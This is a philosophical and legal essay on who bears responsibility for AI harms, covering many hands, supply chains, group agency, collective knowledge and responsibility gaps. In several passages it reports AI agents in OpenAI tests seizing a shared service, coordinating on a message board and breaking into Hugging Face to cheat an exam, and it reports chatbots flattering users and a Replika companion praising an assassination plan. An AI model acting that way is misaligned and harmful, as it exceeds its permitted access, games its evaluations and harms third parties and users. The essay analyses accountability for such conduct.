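Thompson himself raises the objection that a process is also the work of many people. Some will have left, and others will have lacked either knowledge of the fault or the power to fix it. He proposes putting named people in charge of overseeing the structure from then on, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail. For harms that have already happened, the reply works best where an earlier incident had exposed the fault. The case is therefore stronger against whoever let OpenAI's tests resume on 7 July 2026, two days after responders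 found agents in control of a shared service, than against whoever designed the launch checks of April 2025.

Inquiries often avoid naming the individuals at fault. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of witnesses and wrote 567 pages, but declined to judge individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks that leaving out individual responsibility makes an inquiry a poor guide for later decision makers, who can't tell whether the fault lay in the structure or in someone's decision. Witnesses may well talk more freely to investigators who are not looking for culprits, which is an advantage when a company can refuse to let investigators in, but another body must then find out who was at fault.

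### Four barriers to finding out

Even if somebody deserves blame, nobody may accept it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revised the four barriers for machine learning.

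Many hands is one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. She had in mind companies where no one person makes all the decisions, programs written in parts by several teams, and programs that depend on other software and on hardware. A machine-learning pipeline adds more people at every step, and developers often build on models trained elsewhere, which are themselves the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues point out that when users have helped build a system, a company can shift blame onto them. It might, for example, blame people who clicked thumbs-up. They nonetheless regard tracing a harm through borrowed models to its source as a solvable technical problem.

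Another barrier is the habit of calling every fault a bug. In the 1990s, people in the industry described bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", for which nobody in particular had to answer. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, since a statistical model will always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 percent accurate. If a clinic uses it on 10,000 patients, it will misdiagnose about 600, and the developer can describe each error as expected. But people decided that 94 percent was good enough and chose whose skin to test the detector on.

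The computer can also serve as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. A headline in The Times of 22 July 2026, cited by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reads "Rogue AI agent hacked rival platform by itself". No person ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but "by itself" leaves out the rewards OpenAI had set and the tests it had restarted. Agents that plan and write down their reasoning are less like bullets than the software of 1996 was, which is why some philosophers see a separate responsibility gap here. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues instead that the gap reduces to the problem of many hands or to collective agency.

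Cooper and colleagues point out that developers can also use chance as a convenient excuse. A developer can blame a missed tumour on the randomness of training, even though somebody chose to release that model without checking how much models vary from one training run to the next.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies of the 1990s claimed strong property rights in their programs but used licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs did. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in online terms of service, and in companies that cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems. Some manufacturers blame the user instead, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

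These barriers make it hard to identify the people at fault, but they do not mean that no one is at fault. They also change over time. Many researchers set out to correct unfair predictions, though they could have treated them as an unavoidable bug because the historical data really are biased. A developer who ignores the problem today therefore has a much weaker excuse than one who ignored it in 1996.

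### When the hands belong to different companies

A senior manager could in principle ask everyone in a single company what they knew, but nobody has that power over a chain of separate companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how organisations now assemble AI products from services that other companies run and control. One of its examples is exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

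Suppose exam-monitoring software fails to recognise a student and reports her for cheating. The company that trained the model may know that it makes more mistakes on some faces, but not that a university is using it in exams. The software vendor knows about the exams but can't inspect the model. The university knows the student but may not know who trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see the accountability horizon, and it is often only one or two steps away in the supply chain. A proper risk assessment requires knowing how the model was made and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

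The argument's second premise is therefore more plausible here than inside OpenAI, because different organisations have the knowledge and the control. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk. The supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or it may arise only when several companies' components interact. Confidentiality is a poor excuse for the supplier, because the supplier chose it. A risk that arises from interaction is the most plausible example of a harm for which nobody is to blame, but the university has the finished product and could test it on volunteers before an exam.

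Companies also benefit from some of this ignorance. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers offer standard contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. They usually do little to check who their customers are or what they intend, although banks have long had to do so. By Thompson's standard, a provider that could easily have asked and chose not to can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

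It is also unclear whether such a chain is a collective. Amazon, a software vendor and a university have no common plan. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel and colleagues allow for collectives with no shared aim, if one could reasonably expect their members to organise to prevent harm. Companies that are bound by contract and together pose a foreseeable risk to students might qualify, but strangers who reuse the same free software probably would not.

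Regulators sometimes penalise one company in a supply chain without deciding how much blame everyone else deserves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, mentions that the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom, a company in the middle of the chain, $1 million for transmitting automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

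#### Mapping the chains

Researchers have begun to document who supplies whom. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022, starting with 36 large model providers. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as supplying a model, investing or sharing data, from the more than 13,000 documents found. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice.

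Some of the links form loops. A company may buy a model from a provider and send back user data that the provider uses to improve it, so each is a supplier to the other. In such cases, the common picture of a chain from developer to user is misleading, and so is any rule that blames whoever comes first.

A map like this could help an injured person work out which companies to approach, but it can't show that a particular fault passed along a particular link. It is also least complete where people most need help, because the searches began with famous companies and private deals leave no public documents. The map treats each organisation as a single unit, although the original problem of many hands remains within it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts failures of AI accountability into nine categories, treats diluted responsibility inside an organisation and gaps between organisations as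 separate conditions.

### What engineers feel responsible for

People who build machine-learning systems often define their own responsibility narrowly. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. Many did not think that the questions in those guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power or skill to answer them. They tended to see this work as the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain. Building software from separate modules encourages this attitude, because a good module is one that its maker can finish without knowing where it will be used.

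Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common the attitude is among engineers, and even a much larger survey couldn't show that the engineers are right. They describe something closer to diffusion of responsibility, a finding in psychology about how people feel and act in groups. In the classic experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the voice was cut off, 85 percent of those who believed nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others could hear.

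The terms are easy to confuse, partly because some authors use "diffusion" to mean the spreading of duties themselves. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on software that helps doctors make decisions, uses the word this way and argues that gaps in responsibility result from managing this spread badly. Diffusion in the psychological sense, however, does not reduce the blame anyone deserves, because the students who stayed in their seats had the same reason to get help as the students who thought they were alone.

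Diffusion of responsibility can nevertheless help to produce a many-handed harm. Suppose six people in a chat channel all see that a new model flatters its users, and nobody tells the person approving the launch because each assumes another will. Diffusion explains their silence, but all six know about the problem and could report it, so each is answerable for saying nothing.

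## The organisation as the responsible party

The problem of many hands, in its strict sense, arises only if a group can be responsible when none of its members is. A vote by three people shows why some philosophers think this is possible.

Suppose a company asks three reviewers to decide whether to launch a model. Its rule is that a model launches if the tests are sound, the behaviour is acceptable and users will benefit. The reviewers vote on each requirement separately, and the majority decides.

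| | Tests sound? | Behaviour acceptable? | Users benefit? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes |

Each of the three reviewers thinks the model fails a different requirement, so all three would refuse it. But every requirement passes by two votes to one, so the model launches. Philosophers use the term "discursive dilemma" for cases like this, where majority votes on the reasons for a decision give a different result from a vote on the decision itself.

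The members rarely all oppose the result. If each reviewer independently approved each requirement four times out of five, all three would oppose the result in about one vote in eighty. But in about one vote in five, the model would launch even though at least two of the three reviewers would have refused it. Real reviewers influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### How a group can hold a judgement of its own

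Christian List and Philip Pettit argue from such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose the committee also votes directly on whether to launch, and all three members say no. It has now decided that the model meets every requirement, that a model meeting every requirement should launch, and that this model shouldn't launch. To be consistent, it must overrule a majority on at least one of these votes. If it refuses to launch, it can't give a reason, because it has found nothing wrong with the model. If it launches, it acts on a judgement that all its members reject.

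Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives each member equal weight and treats every question alike. A company has to be fairly consistent because its staff, customers and regulators rely on its earlier decisions, so it will sometimes need a judgement that most of the people involved don't share. That judgement still comes entirely from the members' votes, but nobody could work it out from their views on that question alone.

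If the committee meets only once, a sceptic seems right to say that it has no view and that "launch" is just what the rule produced. List and Pettit hold that a group agent must form views and goals, act on them, and correct itself when they conflict. A company that publishes guidelines for its models and changes its procedures after breaking them comes much closer to meeting this standard.

Peter French had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who decides what and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. When executives act through this structure and in line with company policy, the corporation acts intentionally, for its own reasons. In French's example, executives vote on whether an oil company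 should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, but the company's reasons come from its policies.

On French's account, the company released the flattering version E intentionally, since it was following its own rule. But the rule was about approval, not flattery, so the flattery was not intentional. French's later principle of responsive adjustment (1984) is more useful here. If an agent causes harm by accident and then fails to change its ways, we can hold it responsible for the original harm as well. The principle would count against a developer that accidentally trains on its models' written reasoning, notices, and lets it happen again.

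### Pettit's conditions

A group can have judgements without being a suitable target for blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets three conditions, which apply equally to people and groups:

- The agent faces a significant choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge those options.
- It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

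OpenAI appears to have met all three conditions when it launched the GPT-4o update. It could have held the update back, its own guidelines and testers gave it reason to, and its quick withdrawal of the update showed that it had control. A chain of separate companies usually fails the second and third conditions because it has no common procedure for pooling or acting on what its members know.

### Whether the reviewers escape blame

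Pettit's original example has the same pattern of votes as the launch committee. Three employees decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device by voting on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss is bearable. Each opposes the sacrifice, but the group approves it. If the workers' spouses complain, Pettit argues, they can blame only the group, because every member opposed the decision and may not have been able to foresee the result of the procedure. If the group could not be blamed either, there would be a responsibility void.

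Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that Pettit has left out a necessary detail. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if:

1. the person's conduct was the result of an appropriately autonomous choice;
2. the conduct was a causal factor for the outcome;
3. the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They use the familiar test for causation, on which an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. They define the third condition using avoidance potential, written ρ, which measures how likely an action is not to be a cause of the outcome, given what other people might do. A person who did *s* is responsible for outcome *A* only if some eligible alternative *s′* had a higher avoidance potential, so that ρ(*s′*, *A*) > ρ(*s*, *A*). An alternative is eligible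 if we could reasonably demand it. A driver who hands over a car at gunpoint could have refused, but we could not reasonably demand that, so the driver is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows.

Causation is easy to establish in the launch vote because each requirement passed by a single vote. All six yes votes were needed, so any reviewer could have stopped the launch by changing one of their own. If we assume the reviewers voted freely, only the third condition remains. A reviewer who votes no on everything can never help to cause a launch, so this ballot has the highest avoidance potential. But it requires reviewers to reject tests they believe are sound. If voting against one's beliefs is eligible, all three reviewers are responsible for the launch; otherwise none of them is, and Pettit is right.

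Braham and van Hees leave open which of these holds in Pettit's case, but they are more reluctant to allow tactical voting when the members are experts judging facts. Whether a test is sound is a factual question for experts, and a safety review would be worthless if reviewers marked every requirement as failed to get the result they wanted. Considering only the vote, the launch decision therefore looks like a genuine responsibility void.

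However, the reviewers could also compare notes, discover that all three opposed the launch, and ask for a direct vote or go to a manager, all without lying. Braham and van Hees warn that an analysis depends on whose choices it includes, and theirs covers the three voters but not whoever wrote the rule. The void remains only if the reviewers could not have learned of one another's doubts in time and whoever wrote the rule could not have been expected to spot the flaw. That is hard to believe of a meeting, but more plausible for a launch form that collects three people's answers and approves the model automatically.

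In another reply, the philosopher Frank Hindriks argues that giving the correct answer is always eligible, whatever a person believes. If the launched model's behaviour turns out to be harmful, then the second reviewer judged its behaviour correctly, but the first and third were wrong to pass it, and we can ask whether they should have known better.

Whether a void can arise also depends on the voting rule. Under the launch rule, a no vote never helps the model through, so someone who wants to block it always has a safest ballot. Under some other rules, the effect of one answer depends on the other answers. A committee might approve a filter only if the filter works and the model needs it, or keep a model unfiltered only if neither is true. Rules like these may leave no ballot that is safest in every case, and a void can arise even if members may vote however they like.

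#### Voids or unequal blame

Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that responsibility voids are unlikely in committees, but they are less confident about other settings. If two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, they may go to different places, and neither is responsible for the failure to meet because neither had an option that made it less likely. The same can happen when much more is at stake.

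In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees examine whether better procedures could help. They consider three properties of a procedure. It has no dictator if no single person can force whichever outcome they choose. It is complete if somebody is always responsible for every feature of the outcome. It is uniform if everyone responsible for any feature is responsible for exactly the same features. They prove that no procedure can have all three: "If a responsibility game is uniform and complete, then it is dictatorial."

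Suppose the committee must choose between three versions of a model, since a vote on whether to launch has too few possible outcomes to show the problem. The first version is cheap and flattering, the second is expensive and flattering, and the third is cheap and candid. Each gets one vote, and the chair's vote for the first breaks the tie. By the reasoning that Braham and van Hees apply to a hiring committee, the reviewer who voted for the second version is responsible for the launched model being flattering but not for it being cheap. The reviewer who voted for the third is responsible for it being cheap but not for it being flattering. Only the chair is responsible for both.

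Braham and van Hees would rather accept this fragmentation than responsibility voids, although it gives people who want to avoid blame many points to dispute. A company could avoid both by letting one person decide everything, but it would lose the benefit of having several people check its decisions.

A company's responsibility may matter even when some individuals are to blame for a harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses cases in which those individuals' combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is one such case, and the GPT-4o update may be another. If the company is also responsible, it can owe an apology and a remedy on a scale that no employee could provide.

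### Objections to blaming a company

The most basic objection to holding a company responsible is that it has no mind to blame and feels no guilt or shame. Pettit answers in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable agents and that such agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions. A conversable agent is, roughly, one that others can address and that can speak for itself and live up to what it says. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI answered its critics, admitted a wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

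Critics can say that only the people who wrote those statements understood them. Whether this matters depends on what blame is for. A company is the wrong target if the purpose is to make someone feel guilty. But if the purpose is to demand an explanation and a change of conduct, a company can often provide both more fully than any employee, and Pettit's reply seems good enough. A remaining doubt is that founders and investors design a company's goals and can limit its ability to act on moral reasons. This is a good argument for blaming them too, but a weak one for excusing a company that could have acted differently.

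Liability needs even less, because payment compensates the victims and deters others whether or not the company has a mind.

A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, but shareholders lose money and staff, including those who objected, may lose their jobs. Defenders of corporate punishment reply that punishing a person also hurts innocent people, such as the offender's children, and that we distinguish the punishment from its side effects. This reply is fairly convincing for shareholders, because they would have profited had the launch gone well and can usually lose no more than they invested. It is less convincing for employees. If a large fine led OpenAI to cut the Model Behavior team, the people who had warned against the update would bear part of the penalty. This is a reason to prefer remedies aimed at the fault, such as an order to change the launch process or to let outsiders inspect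 it, but it doesn't show that the company was blameless.

The remaining objection is that blaming the company lets individuals off. This can happen, since a company can pay to settle a case without ever saying who approved what. In principle, however, the two kinds of responsibility are independent, so the company can be to blame for its launch process and a manager for ignoring a warning. Pettit argues, conversely, that if only individuals could be responsible, the members of a group would have an incentive to arrange their decisions so that nobody was ever at fault. A company could, for example, split a launch decision into so many small approvals that every signature looked reasonable.

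Prosecutors can design settlements to reach individuals as well as the company. In 2015 the US Department of Justice announced that companies wanting credit for cooperation would have to identify the individuals involved in the misconduct. Whether a company can settle without naming anyone therefore depends on the terms officials choose.

### Knowledge that no employee has whole

Many laws apply only to a defendant who had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. In the United States, courts usually attribute to a company the state of mind of an individual employee, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". This works badly when the relevant knowledge is split between employees.

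The leading case on this problem is *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1987. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the same branch 31 times. Each time he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

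The bank's failure to report was a felony only if it was wilful and part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. An employee might know about the withdrawals but not the duty to report them, while others knew about the duty. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, as well as two former head tellers charged with helping the bank break the law. The First Circuit upheld the bank's convictions.

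Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. As in the launch vote, the organisation can have a state of mind that none of its members has, but here the law combines what members know rather than how they voted. The doctrine would be useful against a developer whose teams don't talk to one another. For example, when OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July 2026, some responders knew about the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incidents did not. Under the doctrine, a court could treat the company as knowing everything its responders knew. But California's lawsuit relies on other laws, and no court has applied the doctrine to these events.

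#### What critics say

The most common criticism is that adding up facts known to different employees can't produce a guilty mind. If Anna knows that a customer withdrew $12,000 and Ben knows that withdrawals above $10,000 need a report, nobody has yet concluded that this withdrawal needs one. Saying that the bank decided not to file the report is a further step, and wilfulness needs some evidence about that step. According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a court can also find wilfulness in a company's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations. This fits the wrong better because it concerns how the bank ran its affairs.

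Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the doctrine of combining employees' knowledge and attributing it to the company was largely a myth, and that the courts said to have applied it usually had evidence of a guilty employee or of deliberate blindness. In 2010 a federal appeals court held, in a case about false claims for government money against the contractor SAIC, that a jury could not combine what innocent employees knew to find that the company knew its claims were false. A developer therefore can't be sure whether a court would combine its employees' knowledge.

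The doctrine could also discourage companies from studying how their products affect users. If a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely users, a court might later count the findings as part of what the company knew. Treating indifference as a ground for liability partly corrects this, but only in flagrant cases, by making a company potentially liable for avoiding finding out.

### Algorithms as part of the company's mind

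Collective knowledge combines what employees know, so it does not help when the relevant information is in a model and no employee has it. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, explained on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that *respondeat superior* depends on an employee's state of mind, but an algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind in law. A lender's software might approve mortgages in a racially discriminatory pattern, or a bank's trading program might use inside information, without any employee having the purpose or knowledge the law requires.

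Looking for a guilty programmer may not help, because often there isn't one. A programmer may have been careless, but many of the most important statutes on corporate misconduct require more than carelessness. Diamantis adds that the present rule rewards companies for replacing staff with software before the software is ready, because they are less likely to be liable for misconduct by software than for the same misconduct by staff.

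In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis proposes treating a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave the same way. Diamantis justifies this with a theory from the philosophy of mind, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers developed in 1998, that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Diamantis applies the idea to companies and the algorithms that help them think. The proposal does not require anyone to believe that the algorithm itself has a mind.

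Diamantis has also defended two proposals that concern conduct more than knowledge. *Algorithms Acting Badly* argues that an algorithm's conduct can count as the company's own because the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it, as it does with employees. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes that a company with substantial control over an algorithm and substantial benefits from it should be liable for harm the algorithm causes as if it were a human employee. A discussion of this model by the NYU Journal of Law & Business points out that companies, like algorithms, have no minds, yet the law already attributes knowledge and intent to them.

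The comparison with employees works best when the employees' state of mind would be obvious. If loan officers kept rejecting qualified Black applicants and accepting white applicants with the same finances, a court could infer that they were discriminating on purpose. It could infer the same about a lender whose software did this, unless the lender had another explanation. The comparison is less helpful in the Hugging Face case. An employer is usually liable only for what employees do within their job and at least partly for its benefit, so it might not be liable for employees who broke into another company to cheat on an internal exam. Many of the agents had noted that the attack was outside their task, and it is debatable how much control OpenAI had over them by then.

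It is also unclear how much of a model's contents the company would count as knowing. A language model can recite medical textbooks, but it would be absurd to say that its developer therefore knows every side effect of every drug. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto keep the notebook at hand, consult it regularly and trust what it contains. By that standard, a company's mind would include a risk score that staff act on every day but not a log that nobody opens. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make such distinctions measurable, with formal metrics of corporate knowledge that a company could record and a court could examine.

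The proposal would not cover some harms even with a perfect measure. Suppose a hospital had asked its nurses, instead of software, to pick the patients whose care would probably cost the most. The nurses would have known they were selecting by cost, but they might not have realised they were passing over sicker Black patients. In that case, the hospital would have been no more guilty of intentional discrimination than it was with the software.

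## Do learning systems leave a responsibility gap?

When a system causes harm, its developer has one excuse that would cover both the company and its staff, namely that the system learned the harmful behaviour and nobody could have predicted it. If the excuse is valid, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a learning system has caused harm that nobody could control or foresee well enough to be blamed for. Unlike the problem of many hands, such a gap could arise even if one person had built and run the whole system.

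### The argument from control

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so a buyer who follows it takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the maker. People who burn down their houses with candles are responsible for the fire, but if a candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

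Machines that go on learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that the executive misses a costly meeting. In another, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. The argument has two premises:

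1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. In a growing class of cases, nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can predict or control what it will do.
3. So in those cases nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias thinks programmers lose control by degrees. Those who write every instruction can find and fix every error, but those who train a neural network can only infer what it has learned by testing it. A network that also learns by trial and error while in use changes after the tests and has to make mistakes to improve. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

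The second premise is weaker for a system that finishes training before release. OpenAI could test the exact version of GPT-4o it was about to launch, whereas the lift's maker could not test what the lift would learn later. But even for the lift, the premise is true only of particular actions. The maker could not have predicted that specific wait, but could have predicted that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting.

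Matthias rejects this reply. He writes that knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that any given lift will, so statistics don't help decide who is responsible. But we blame a drug company for hiding how often patients react badly to a drug, even though it can't predict which patients will. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might similarly be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a different point, but it concerns the decision that the maker did control.

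### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI threatens several kinds of responsibility, each in a different way.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A partly automated car crashes in a way that no driver, carmaker or supplier could have predicted |
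| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare agency uses a contractor's software, and the contractor won't explain its errors |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that users' well-being is somebody else's concern |

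Matthias described only the culpability gap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced it long before machines could learn. The other gaps have different remedies. For example, the welfare agency could refuse to buy software from a contractor who won't explain it, even if no one got better at predicting what the software will do.

A gap in active responsibility may be a reason to blame someone. Many of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought that ethical questions belonged to other people in the supply chain. If they were wrong, their failure to see their duty would help explain a harm without excusing them.

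### The case against a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees with both the pessimists who would halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machines. They probably are, but people can also use that flexibility to blame the wrong person.

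The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim about control in the case of autonomous weapons. Commanders may not choose whom such a weapon kills, but they usually choose whether to send it. Someone who sets off a device that will kill one of two people at random can't pick the victim either, and is plainly responsible for the death. Similarly, a developer who can't predict a chatbot's replies still decides whether to release it. This answers only half of the argument, since people can control a release and still have no idea what kind of harm will follow.

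Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a gap would occur. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone, makes no effort to anticipate its risks and sends it out. It injures bystanders in a way that she could not have predicted in any detail. She is obviously to blame, because she took no care. So are people who ignore a risk they know about or who want the harm to happen.

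People who believe in the gap therefore face a dilemma. If they say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, their view is absurd. If they say that it excuses only careful people, they have to explain what the autonomy adds, because we don't usually blame careful people when an ordinary machine fails either. Königs does not deny that gaps exist, but says that nobody has specified the cases in which they arise. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the present concept defective and proposing to split it in two.

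#### Cases where a human would be guilty

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap by comparing the machine with a person in its place. There is a gap when nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who did the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the comparison depends on details of the imaginary case that the definition leaves open. In some cases, though, those details are clear enough to make the comparison.

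*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. When Chail told his AI companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan very wise. Under English law, a friend who said these things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. A chatbot can't be guilty, because the law does not treat it as having a mind, and presumably nobody at the company meant to encourage anyone.

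Krook expects harder cases as AI agents begin to hire people through online job platforms. A user might ask an agent for something legal, and the agent might break the law to get it by paying a courier who does not know what is in the parcel. The user, the courier and the developer could then all lack the intent the crime requires.

In such cases one kind of blame is missing, though other kinds may remain. Nobody behind the chatbot deserves the blame that a human accomplice would, but somebody may deserve blame for releasing a companion that approved of whatever its user said. Similarly, if 700 people had attacked Hugging Face, they would have been guilty of a deliberate break-in, whereas the people who ran OpenAI's tests were at most careless. The gap is the difference between the blame we would expect for such an act and the blame that anyone deserves.

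#### Whether it would matter

The usual worry about responsibility gaps is that developers who can't be blamed will stop taking care. Königs replies that if gaps arise only when people have already taken due care, developers still have an incentive to be careful, because careless ones can still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation.

The reply works only if we know what due care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. But engineers know roughly what reasonable precautions for a bridge are, while people still dispute what they are for AI. Until that dispute is settled, a developer can always claim that it was careful. The standard of care, which courts approach through negligence law,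 is therefore more important than whether gaps exist in theory.

### An unbroken chain of intentions

Most critics of the gap look for one person who could have acted differently. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks at the whole pipeline. Martin Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. The article appeared in the journal PNAS in October, and its argument runs as follows:

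1. No machine-learning system can learn anything until a person has given it an objective.
2. People also choose the training data, the setting in which others will use the system, the prompts, and what to do when it fails.
3. So every output goes back to intentional choices by people we can identify.
4. Each of these people is responsible to the extent that they intended the particular output, or knew or should have known that something of the kind might happen.

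Hilbert numbers five layers of choices from 0 to 4. The last column below applies them to the GPT-4o update.

| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should achieve | Investors, developer | Rewarding thumbs-up clicks |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Developer | Combining several changes in one model |
| 2. Deployment | Audience, instructions and safeguards | Provider, deployer | Launching despite the testers' unease |
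| 3. Use | Prompts | Users | Asking for advice |
| 4. Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | Users, operators | Withdrawing the update within days |

Hilbert compares two dice to show how responsibility can diminish along the chain. Someone who makes a die with one face knows how it will land, and so intends the result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die intends the odds but not any particular roll. If some damage follows whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, the maker can't say when this will happen but can work out how likely it is. A clear warning may be enough to shift responsibility to whoever keeps rolling. On this view, a language model is a die with an enormous number of faces, whose odds the developer has shaped through data and training.

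The comparison is a good answer to Matthias's dismissal of statistics. Makers who know the odds of a harm can decide whether to accept them, and we can judge that decision without asking whether they foresaw a particular roll. But the odds have to be right. Hilbert gives the chance of five equal rolls as 0.01 percent, which is correct for five sixes. The chance of rolling any number five times in a row is six times as high, about 0.08 percent, so a warning with the lower figure would have misled the buyer.

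Anyone can calculate a fair die's odds from its shape, but a developer has to estimate a model's odds by testing it, and only for behaviour that somebody thinks to look for. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply out of a million. A test of 10,000 replies has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but a billion replies to the public would include about a thousand cases. The developer is more like someone selling a die without knowing how many faces it has. That can be careless too, but the fault lies in how they tested the model and how widely they released it, not in intending those odds.

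### What intention leaves out

An intentional choice can have unintended results, which limits what the chain can prove. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to say that you don't intend the means you take to your own ends. A general who bombs a town to terrify the enemy can't claim that the deaths were unintended, because the terror depends on them. But a general who bombs a weapons factory may know that some neighbours will die, even though their deaths are no part of the plan. Anscombe's remark doesn't apply to such side effects, and in the same essay, *War and Murder*, she insisted on the difference between what people intend and what they merely foresee.

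The invented company with five versions of a chatbot did not intend version E's flattery, even though it chose the metric on purpose and flattery was part of why people approved of E. People use something as a means to an end only if it figures in their plan, and nobody at the company had thought about flattery. If a manager had learned that flattery was getting the clicks and released E for that reason, Anscombe's remark would apply, and the flattery would be intended.

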